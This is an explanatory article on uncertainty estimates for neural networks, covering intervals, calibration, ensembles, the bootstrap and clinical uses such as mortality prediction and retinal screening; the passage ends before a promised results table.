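# Why uncertainty estimates for neural networks matter in medicine, reinforcement learning and fairness testing

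## What a neural network's interval does and does not say

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction may be wrong. Engineers train a neural network, which is a kind of program, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers in a large set of examples. Given a new scan or patient record, the network normally returns one answer, such as a length or a label. That answer looks the same whether the training examples included thousands of similar cases or none. An interval around the answer, or a list of other possible answers, lets the people who have to act on it see the difference.

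Suppose a network measures a tumour on a scan at 22 mm, and the hospital's surgeons operate on tumours above 30 mm. If the 90% interval around that measurement runs from 20 to 24 mm, the surgeons can leave the tumour alone. If it runs from 12 to 32 mm, they can't tell from the scan whether to operate. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the tumour exceeds 30 mm is about 9% with the wide interval and practically zero with the narrow one.

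### Which question a range answers

Both ranges in this example are prediction intervals, meant to contain the outcome of one new case with a stated probability. Here the outcome is the size of this patient's tumour, which is what the surgeon wants to know.

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the average true diameter of all tumours that the network measures at 22 mm. If doctors later measured 400 such tumours by hand, and the network's errors were as large as in the 12-to-32 case, the 90% confidence interval for the average would run from about 21.5 to 22.5 mm. A surgeon who mistook this for a range for one patient's tumour would think its size was known far more precisely than it is. Measuring a hundred times as many tumours would make the confidence interval ten times narrower but leave the prediction interval at 12 to 32 mm. The 90% refers to the procedure,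 meaning that if many teams repeated the study, 90% of their intervals would contain the true average.

Credible intervals come from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible diameters (the prior), updates it with the scan, and reports a range that holds 90% of the updated probability. Given the prior and the scan, the diameter has a 90% probability of lying in that range, which is how people often want to read a confidence interval. The range depends on the prior, so for the same scan, an analyst who starts from records in which most tumours measure under 15 mm will report a lower range than one who starts from a surgical ward's records of larger tumours.

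A prediction set is the counterpart of a prediction interval for categories. It is a list of labels meant to include the true one with a stated probability. For one scan the set might contain only "benign", and for another it might contain "benign" and "low-grade". *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes conformal prediction, one method for building such sets, in which the user chooses the probability.

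Authors do not use the terms "confidence interval" and "prediction interval" consistently. For example, Weytjens (2025), a textbook chapter in *Uncertainty*, gives the regression formula for a prediction interval but calls the result a confidence interval. Checking what a range is supposed to contain is safer than relying on its name.

### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. An interval needs to have the promised coverage and be narrow enough to act on, and it is easy to achieve either by giving up the other. For example, a range of 0 to 300 mm covers every tumour but is too wide to be useful, while a range of 21.9 to 22.1 mm is narrow enough but usually misses the true size.

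An interval's stated coverage can be far from its true coverage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They asked each model to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the narrowest range, one year either side, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability, based on United States life tables, was 9.6%.

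Intervals with correct average coverage can also fail badly for some cases. If one tumour in ten is large enough to need surgery, intervals that cover 94% of the small tumours and 54% of the large ones still cover 90% overall.

### Calibration

Many networks output a probability but no range, so the property to check is calibration, the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table shows this comparison for an invented network that labelled 1,000 tumours benign or malignant.

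| Stated confidence | Tumours | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 85% | 12 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

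Here that is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 12, or 9.5 percentage points. Most of it comes from the top bin, where an average confidence of 97% on 500 tumours implies 15 errors, but the network made 75.

ECE changes with the choice of bins, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that binning tends to understate the true calibration error. A low ECE also does not prove that a network is useful. If 30% of tumours are malignant, a network that outputs a 30% risk for every scan is perfectly calibrated but does not help doctors choose whom to treat.

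The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It needs no bins and also penalises uninformative answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score fifteen language models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 generations. Lower scores are better, and picking among four answers at random while always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

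### Why a softmax output is not a reliable probability

A classifier's probabilities come from a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The calculation does not ensure that they match real-world frequencies. Scores of 2 for benign and 0 for malignant give 88% and 12%, while scores of 4 and 0 give 98% and 2%.

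Training tends to push the scores up. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. *The Devil in the Margin* (2021) points out that this loss reaches its minimum only when that label gets 100%. Even when the network already classifies an example correctly, raising the label's probability from 88% to 98% cuts the example's loss from 0.13 to 0.02. Training therefore keeps raising the scores after the labels are right, according to Wei, Xie and colleagues in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022). The extra confidence does no harm on the training set, where nearly every answer is correct, but wrong answers on new cases get scores that are just as inflated. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a network trained on ten kinds of object gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image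 from outside its training distribution.

Guo and colleagues documented the effect in image classifiers. On photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 4.85%, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Late in training, a variant of the larger network reduced its error on test images from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on the same images rose, so its probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though the team did not claim to have shown causes.

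To fix this, they recommend temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number T, fitted on held-out cases, before the softmax step. In the tumour example, T = 2 turns 98% back into 88%. Temperature scaling lowered the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Accuracy did not change, because dividing all scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest.

For the same reason, temperature scaling does little to help choose which cases to check. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, the fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the ranking of items by confidence did not change. A team that reviews the tenth of items with the lowest confidence would review the same items before and after scaling.

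Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested recent image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found them underconfident, unlike the networks studied in 2017. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6. On heavily corrupted photographs, however, temperature scaling raised the ECE of another recent network, EVA, by between 1.8 and 3.4 points. The ImageNet results also did not carry over to four sets of medical images, so a hospital has to measure calibration on its own patients. On the medical images, convolutional networks, the older type, were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, and temperature scaling helped less on three of the four sets.

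A language model's calibration depends partly on its stage of training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. By this measure, models were well calibrated after their initial training on text. Later tuning by reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports the same loss of calibration after reinforcement learning for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

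These base models also train on cross-entropy, so the loss alone cannot explain overconfidence. Averaged over the whole population of cases, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The image classifiers became overconfident after they had fitted a finite training set almost perfectly, when only more confident predictions could lower the loss further.

Users mostly see the tuned models, which still state too much confidence on average. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. On the lifespan questions, however, models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 53.5% confidence against a true rate of 54.2%, while ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%.

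### Lack of data and plain chance

An interval of 12 to 32 mm can be wide for two reasons. The scan may be blurred, so that tumours of many sizes would produce the same image. Uncertainty from such noise or chance is called aleatoric, and more training data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Or the training set may have contained few tumours like this one. Uncertainty from a lack of data or knowledge is called epistemic, and more data can reduce it. Weytjens gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that confidently classifies a picture of a camel as one or the other. The first problem calls for a sharper scan and the second for more training examples, but the interval's width does not show which applies, since fewer observations and noisier ones both widen it.

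A single softmax output does not show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. The standard approach compares several plausible networks, such as an ensemble of separately trained ones, using entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two. The networks' average individual entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and any additional entropy in their average prediction counts as epistemic. If two networks both output 50% malignant, their average prediction and each individual prediction have 1 bit of entropy, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one outputs 0% and the other 100%, the average prediction is still 50%, with 1 bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has none, so the whole bit comes from disagreement and counts as epistemic.

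Researchers dispute whether such a split works beyond tidy examples, and they disagree even about the definitions. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to exactly two, a probability of 0 or 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities consider it to be at its maximum here, while those who define it by how many possibilities remain consider it close to its minimum.

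In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used twelve methods to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on ImageNet. The rank correlations between the two estimates were 0.78 to 0.99, so they carried nearly the same information. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rare in the training data, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Two estimators built for different purposes had a correlation of only 0.15, which suggests that the problem lies more with the usual formulas than with the idea of separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

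Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against the idea that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data removes. In Young's construction, all training data come from one setting, where the labels are coin flips, but the network must predict in a second setting, where every label equals the same hidden bit. A single observation from the second setting reveals the bit, but no amount of data from the first does. The construction is extreme, and the uncertainty shrinks once even a small fraction of the data comes from the second setting. It is still relevant to hospitals, where another ten thousand scans from an old scanner may provide no information about errors on a new one.

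*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024), however, claims to separate epistemic uncertainty reliably by collecting more data wherever the model is uncertain, retraining it, and counting as epistemic whatever uncertainty disappears. This can work for a laboratory that is able to collect such data, but it is too slow for a patient who needs a decision today. Young's example also shows that the result depends on where the new data come from.

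Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose a needless operation carries a loss of 1 and a missed large tumour a loss of 5. If there is a 9% chance that the tumour exceeds 30 mm, the expected loss is 0.45 from waiting and 0.91 from operating. The surgeons should wait, unless a second scan would settle the question and itself carry a loss of less than 0.45. An interval of 40 to 60 mm is as wide as one of 12 to 32 mm, but it leaves almost no uncertainty about whether to operate. This definition seems the sounder guide for a hospital. The terms epistemic and aleatoric are still useful for asking what might reduce an error, but a separate score for each deserves suspicion.

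### From an interval to a test

A confidence interval can also be used to test a claim. Suppose the network's maker claims that its measurements are right on average, so that the mean error is 0 mm. A hospital checks 400 scans and obtains a 90% confidence interval for the mean error of 0.4 to 1.4 mm. The hospital rejects the claim because the interval does not contain zero. If the claim were true, 90% of such intervals would contain zero, so this rule would reject a true claim 10% of the time. With 95% intervals, the rate is 5%. An interval that contains zero does not prove the claim. For example, an interval from −0.3 to 0.7 mm is compatible with a mean error of 0 mm, but also with one of 0.5 mm.

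### Choosing actions

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train systems that choose a series of actions. The learner, called the agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In tumour follow-up, the situation could be the latest measurement and the patient's age. The actions could be to operate or to scan again in three months, and the reward could be a score for the patient's later health. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A value function gives the total future reward expected from a situation, or from an action in it, under a given policy. Agents learn these values from limited experience, so a value can have an interval, just as a diameter can.

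### What people do with the interval

A hospital can rely on the network when the whole interval lies on one side of 30 mm and hand the scan over to a radiologist when the interval includes 30 mm. This works only if the doubtful cases have wider intervals. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that the people using such a system often have information that the model lacks, so a handover can help even where more training data would not.

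An agent can also use intervals to choose which action to try. Under a rule called optimism, it picks the action whose value interval has the highest upper end, and so gathers experience with actions it has rarely taken. Where a bad experiment would injure a patient, it is safer to choose by the lower end.

The remaining use is to test a claim, such as that a model has a stated accuracy or that two groups of job applicants do not differ. This requires correct coverage, because an interval labelled 95% that covers the true value 80% of the time will reject true claims 20% of the time.

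## One patient's risk of death under many equally accurate networks

A network that predicts which patients will die in hospital could help doctors decide whom to treat more aggressively. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) measured how much one patient's predicted risk depends on randomness in training. Their main data came from MIMIC-III, a public database covering 46,520 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, of whom 9,974 died during their stay. The network took in each patient's age and sex, along with medications, laboratory results and clinical notes in one-day blocks, and returned a probability of death.

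The team first searched for the best training settings, then used them to train 200 networks on the same data. The networks differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

The 200 networks performed almost identically by the usual measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a network gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On the test patients, it averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation across networks of 0.003. Calibration was also good, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.6 percentage points. But the predicted risks for some patients varied widely between networks, by as much as 57.5 percentage points. Patients who survived tended to have smaller spreads.

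Both findings can be true because accuracy and calibration are averages over all patients. Suppose two patients both survive, and one network gives them risks of 10% and 40% while another gives them 40% and 10%. The two networks get identical scores, but a doctor treating either patient would receive very different advice depending on which network was used.

The disagreement also affected decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own threshold, set so that the network flagged 70% of the patients who died. They show one patient for whom the networks gave the same result and another whom some networks flagged and others didn't. Whether a doctor was warned about the second patient would depend on which seed the developer used. Performance on men and women also varied with the seed, and networks that did better on men tended to do worse on women (a correlation of −0.44).

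The problem is older than neural networks. Stern, a cardiovascular physician, describes a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues compared three methods of predicting deaths in intensive care. The methods were similarly well calibrated and separated survivors from non-survivors about equally well, but two of them gave the same patients very different risks.

### From several networks to an interval

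The simplest way to measure this instability is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starts and compare the risks they predict for one patient, as Dusenberry and colleagues did. The table gives an invented example with five networks, where doctors treat the patient if the predicted risk exceeds 22%.

| Network | Risk p | p(1 − p) | (p − 0.20)² | Decision at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
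| 1 | 12% | 0.1056 | 0.0064 | wait |
| 2 | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0025 | wait |
| 3 | 18% | 0.1476 | 0.0004 | wait |
| 4 | 24% | 0.1824 | 0.0016 | treat |
| 5 | 31% | 0.2139 | 0.0121 | treat |
| Average | 20% | 0.1554 | 0.0046 | wait |

The mean risk is 20%, so a doctor who sees only the mean will wait, even though two of the five networks would lead to treatment. The standard deviation of the five risks is about 7.6 points. If the risks from retrained networks follow a bell curve, 90% of them will fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, or between about 8% and 32%. Five networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and allowing for that widens the range to about 2% to 38%. With 200 networks, the analyst can drop the ten lowest and ten highest risks and report the range of the rest, without assuming a bell curve.

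Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of networks is a mistake, because it gives an interval for the average risk that endless retraining would produce. With 200 networks and the same spread, the standard error of the mean would be only half a point, even though the training data included no additional patients.

The split of an ensemble's entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts has a counterpart for variance. If each of M networks predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the outcome, and μ̄ is the average of the means, then

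total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term, the average of the members' variances, is the aleatoric part, and the second, the variance of their means, is the epistemic part. For a numerical outcome such as length of stay, the network must output both a mean and a variance. If the outcome is coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival, a predicted risk of p already implies a variance of p(1 − p).

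In the example, the total is 0.1554 + 0.0046 = 0.16. Five networks that all gave 20% would have the same total, since 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, but their second term would be zero. As with entropy, only the second term shows how much the networks disagree.

### Resampling the patients

Different random starts leave out an important source of error, because all the networks learn from the same patients. If the training records happen to include unusually few deaths among people like this patient, all five risks will be too low together. The bootstrap imitates the effect of having collected different patients:

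1. From n training records, draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some records will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole development of the model on this sample, including any selection of predictors.
3. Use the new model to calculate the patient's risk.
4. Repeat these steps, perhaps 1,000 times, and take the middle 90% of the risks as the interval.

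*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applied the bootstrap to two regression models of death within 30 days of a heart attack. One model used data from 40,830 patients and the other used data from 500, of whom 35 died. The model based on 500 patients estimated one person's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide most decisions.

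The bootstrap takes a lot of computation for neural networks, since every repetition means training another network. Each network also learns from less information, because a given record has about a 37% chance of never being drawn. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021) note in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks* that each network therefore trains on only about 63% of the distinct cases. They cite several studies in which varying only the random starts gave more accurate predictions and better uncertainty estimates than the bootstrap did.

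Some analysts skip the fourth step and instead measure how far each new risk lies from the original network's risk. Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, show that this counts the randomness of training twice, once for the new network and once for the original. Suppose changing the patients and changing the seed independently produce standard deviations of 8 and 6 points. The correct combined standard deviation is √(64 + 36), or 10 points, but counting the seed's effect twice gives √(64 + 36 + 36), or 11.7. They instead train about 100 networks on the original data and measure how far each new risk lies from those networks' average risk.

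Some methods use less computation than an ensemble by drawing many predictions from a single network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, and a Bayesian network gives some of its weights a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Dusenberry and colleagues built a Bayesian version with 7.2 million parameters, compared with 6.2 million for each of the 200 networks in the ensemble. Its spread of risks looked similar to the ensemble's for the four patients they plotted. This is encouraging but limited evidence, and Ben Arie and Gorfine cite earlier work in which 95% Bayesian intervals from networks contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

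### What resampling leaves out

Random starts and the bootstrap both miss errors that every version of a model shares. They also hold fixed the type of model, the way staff measure each predictor and the source hospital. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) varied all three in models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They combined 33 modelling approaches, 6 ways of handling the data and 3 hospitals, and trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples. The resulting 59,400 models then estimated risks for the same 100 patients.

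When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's risks spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the span with 10,000 training patients averaged 39 points and was 99 for one patient. At a 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of these models disagreed with the majority about a patient, compared with 1% when only the sample varied. The AUC averaged 0.92 to 0.93 throughout.

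These models were regressions and decision trees, and the large training sets were synthetic, so the figures do not apply directly to neural networks. The 39 points also include variation from models trained on patients from Rome and Malmö, while all 100 test patients came from Leuven. A Leuven hospital with enough of its own records could avoid that part of the variation, but a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere could not. The results still show that a bootstrap interval can shrink to a few points while most of the uncertainty remains.

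### Why the interval has to be about the probability

All these ranges are for a patient's risk of death, whereas a prediction interval would be for the outcome itself. Prediction intervals work well for numerical outcomes. In *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020) train a network to output a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, then use held-out cases to adjust the bounds until their average coverage is correct.

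A patient either survives or dies, and if the true risk of death is 20%, the prediction "survives" is right 80% of the time. A prediction set with 90% coverage for such patients must usually include both "survives" and "dies", and the doctor learns nothing from a set that includes both. Knowing the risk exactly would not fix this, because the remaining uncertainty is chance.

The useful estimate is therefore a confidence interval for the true risk, which is the share of patients with the same record who die. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that such an interval cannot be narrow without assumptions about how records relate to deaths. This holds even if 90% intervals only have to contain the true risk for 90% of patients on average.

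Imagine two hospitals where no two patients have identical records. In the first, every patient has a 20% risk of death. In the second, each patient's record completely determines whether they die, but the pattern is so irregular that deaths look like random draws with a probability of 20%. No dataset can distinguish the two hospitals. Every true risk in the second hospital is either 0% or 100%, so a valid procedure has to produce intervals that contain those values often enough. It produces the same intervals for the first hospital, because the same data could have come from either.

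Barber's theorem gives a lower bound on the average length of the intervals. If every patient has a true risk t of at most one half, and the permitted error rate α is smaller than t, the bound is 1 − α/(2t). With t = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the intervals must average at least 75 percentage points, however many patients are in the training data.

Narrower intervals require an assumption, usually that patients with similar records have similar risks. This is reasonable in medicine, but an analyst cannot confirm it from the data alone. The ensemble and the bootstrap both depend on a similar assumption.

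Another option is to estimate the risk for a group of patients, which is easier than estimating it for one. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer model tested on new patients. Among patients with a predicted recurrence risk of 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%, a sign that the model may have been underestimating their risk. A hospital can check such an interval against its own records. But everyone with a predicted risk of 20% gets the same interval, including patients for whom the networks in an ensemble would predict different risks.

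### Whether doctors and patients should see the interval

Riley and colleagues argue in the *BMJ* that prediction models should report the uncertainty of each risk. This lets regulators and doctors see how much evidence supports an estimate and which groups of patients had too little training data. They do not recommend showing the uncertainty to every patient by default, since some people find even a single probability hard to interpret and others may become more anxious. But a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and wrote that an interval around it might have changed the treatment.

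The opposing argument comes from decision theory. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) hold that someone who must decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility, however uncertain the estimate. They were discussing whether to adopt a model, but the reasoning also applies to one patient. Suppose a needless treatment carries a loss of 22 and failing to treat a patient who would otherwise die carries a loss of 78, which puts the threshold for treatment at a 22% risk. With a risk of p, the expected loss is 22(1 − p) from treating and 78p from waiting. Both are linear in p, so averaging them over the five networks gives the same result as using the mean risk of 20%, which is 17.6 for treating and 15.6 for waiting. The doctor should therefore wait, just as if all five networks had given 20%.

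This argument is correct for a forced choice, but only if the mean is the right one. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted regression equation gave him a risk of 5.1%, but the mean of his bootstrap distribution was 4.7%, so accounting for uncertainty reversed the decision. A developer may therefore have to calculate the spread even if the doctor never sees it.

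The main reply is that doctors often have a third option, which is to order a test, wait for more measurements or ask a colleague. If further information could show which of the five networks had the right risk, the doctor would treat in two cases and wait in three. The expected loss would fall from 15.6 to 13.4, so the information would be worth up to 2.2. If all five networks gave 20%, the information would be worth nothing, because the doctor would wait anyway.

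The same calculation can guide research. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) applied it to a heart attack model built from 1,000 patients, with patients treated if their risk was above 2%. After deducting the harm of needless treatment, using the model was worth 6 more correctly treated patients per 10,000, and knowing the correct risks would have been worth 11. Vickers and colleagues accept this use of uncertainty, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

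The reply does not apply to every test. If a blood test detects a known share of the patients who will die and wrongly flags a known share of the rest, its value depends only on the mean risk, and it may be worth ordering even when all the networks agree. The interval matters when new information helps determine which risk estimate is right, such as information from a colleague who has treated many similar patients.

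On balance, there is a good case for giving doctors the interval wherever they can seek such information, provided they know what it includes. A different modelling method or another hospital's data might have put a patient's risk above 22%, even when a bootstrap interval of 18% to 21% would seem to settle the decision to wait.

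## Retinal screening that sends uncertain images to a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, but treatment can prevent sight loss if doctors find the damage early. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and clinicians grade each photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (most advanced). Patients at grade 2 or above should see an eye specialist. Most photographs show no disease, so a network that graded the easy ones would save clinicians a lot of time, provided doctors still graded the hard ones.

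Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested whether a network's uncertainty could identify the retinal photographs that were hard to diagnose. They developed their networks on 35,126 photographs from a public competition and tested them on 53,576 others.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a training technique. At each training step, the computer sets a random share of the network's internal units to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, and a given photograph then always produces the same output. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

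1. Run the photograph through the network with a random set of units switched off, and record the probability of disease.
2. Repeat this with a new random set each time. Leibig and colleagues used 100 passes, which took less than 0.2 seconds per photograph.
3. Use the mean of the probabilities as the prediction.
4. Use their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

For one diseased eye in the study, every pass gave 100%, so the standard deviation was zero. A healthy eye had a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 14 points, and the network classified it correctly because the mean was below 50%. Another healthy eye had a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 27 points, and the network wrongly classified it as diseased.

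The method approximates a Bayesian calculation, in which the training data determine a probability distribution over all possible weights and the prediction averages over that distribution. The exact calculation is not feasible for a network with millions of weights, so statisticians replace the distribution with a simpler one and adjust it to be as close as possible to the original. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that ordinary training with dropout can be understood as making this adjustment. Each pass with dropout on then uses weights drawn from the simpler distribution, so it acts like one member of an ensemble.

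The approximation is rough, since engineers choose the share of units to switch off and a larger share usually widens the spread. Leibig and colleagues chose 20% in most layers to balance accurate predictions against useful uncertainties. The standard deviation is therefore not a margin of error with known coverage, but for referral it only has to rank the photographs in roughly the right order.

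### The referral curve

The referral rule ranks all photographs by uncertainty, sends the most uncertain share to a doctor and leaves the rest to the network. Researchers call this selective prediction. They plot the network's accuracy on the photographs it keeps against the share sent to the doctor. If the uncertainty were unrelated to the network's errors, the curve would be flat, because removing photographs at random does not change the accuracy on the rest.

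Referring the most uncertain 20% of images raised accuracy at detecting retinopathy of any grade from about 87% to about 90%, while random referral left it at about 87%. For detecting grade 2 or above, the AUC rose from 0.927 with no referral to 0.956 with 30% referred. On Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, it rose from 0.955 to 0.978.

At 87% accuracy, the network misclassifies 130 of every 1,000 photographs. If it refers 200 of them to doctors, it gets about 80 of the remaining 800 wrong. Doctors therefore read 200 photographs to catch about 50 errors, assuming they make none of their own. They don't see the other 80 misclassified photographs because the network's uncertainty about them was relatively low.

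A single pass with dropout off also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, since a probability near 50% is less decisive than one near 0% or 100%. For detecting retinopathy of any grade, Leibig and colleagues found that referring photographs by this measure did worse than referring them at random until about 30% had gone to a doctor. The spread across passes, by contrast, was high in some of the cases where a doctor would hesitate. With a cut-off of 20 points, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients whose other eye had a different diagnosis, compared with about 8% of those not referred.

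### Three eye diseases and 242,000 photographs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma (which damages the optic nerve) and age-related macular degeneration (which destroys central vision). They used three versions of a vision transformer, a recent type of image network. One was trained on general images, another was trained on 1.6 million retinal photographs, and the third used a training loss designed to improve calibration.

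Besides dropout and ensembles, the team tried test-time augmentation, which runs 20 slightly altered copies of a photograph through the network and measures the spread of the outputs. The table gives results for the general-purpose network. "Share kept" is the largest share of photographs that the network could classify without a doctor at an error rate of 5%.

| Disease | Measure | Single pass | Dropout | Altered copies |
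|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | ECE (points) | 25.7 | 26.4 | 18.3 |
| | Share kept | 4.7% | 2.3% | 57.3% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | ECE (points) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| | Share kept | 3.6% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Glaucoma | ECE (points) | 17.1 | 17.5 | 5.9 |
| | Share kept | 43.7% | 36.0% | 60.8% |

Altered copies helped greatly with two diseases but worsened results for the third. The network was best calibrated on diabetic retinopathy, yet it had to send almost all of those photographs to a doctor, so good calibration did not guarantee useful referral. The loss designed to improve calibration gave a higher ECE than the usual loss on all three diseases.

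For diabetic retinopathy, no method let any of the three networks grade more than 6% of photographs without a doctor at a 5% error rate, so doctors would still have to read at least 94%. Even the 6% came from ranking photographs by predicted probability of disease, which is a risk score rather than an estimate of uncertainty.

This is weaker evidence against Monte Carlo dropout than it seems. Jebeli and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a final layer, so dropout acted only there, and the members of each ensemble shared everything else. Predictions could therefore vary little between passes. The classifiers were also weak on diabetic retinopathy, with AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.82, which limited how much a better ranking of photographs by uncertainty could help. Even after referring the most uncertain 10% of photographs, they got at least 22% of the rest wrong.

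The team also built prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%, but the raw sets, taken from the networks' own probabilities, contained the true label only 0% to 37% of the time. Many of the raw sets were probably empty, because with two possible labels, a set containing the more probable one would be right about three times in four for diabetic retinopathy. Jebeli and colleagues do not explain how they built the raw sets, but including a label only when its probability reached 90% would produce this pattern. Conformal prediction, which adjusts the sets using held-out labelled photographs, raised coverage to between 86% and 95%.

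### New cameras and new populations

All these methods compare versions of a network trained on the same data, so under distribution shift the versions can all be wrong with high confidence at the same time.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect by corrupting test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities. Every method's calibration worsened as the corruption increased. On ImageNet, the median ECE across the corruptions was 10.2 points for an ordinary network, 7.2 after temperature scaling, 4.3 with dropout and 3.2 with an ensemble of ten. For the worst quarter of corruptions, dropout's ECE was 10.9 points or more. Dropout applied only before the last layer had a median of 7.1, hardly better than temperature scaling, which is another reason not to judge full dropout by the retinal benchmark.

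In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested a shift that a hospital might face. They trained networks on photographs from the United States and applied them to 2,929 photographs from India, where clinics had used different cameras on a different population. The table shows the results for Monte Carlo dropout on the photographs that the network did not send to a doctor.

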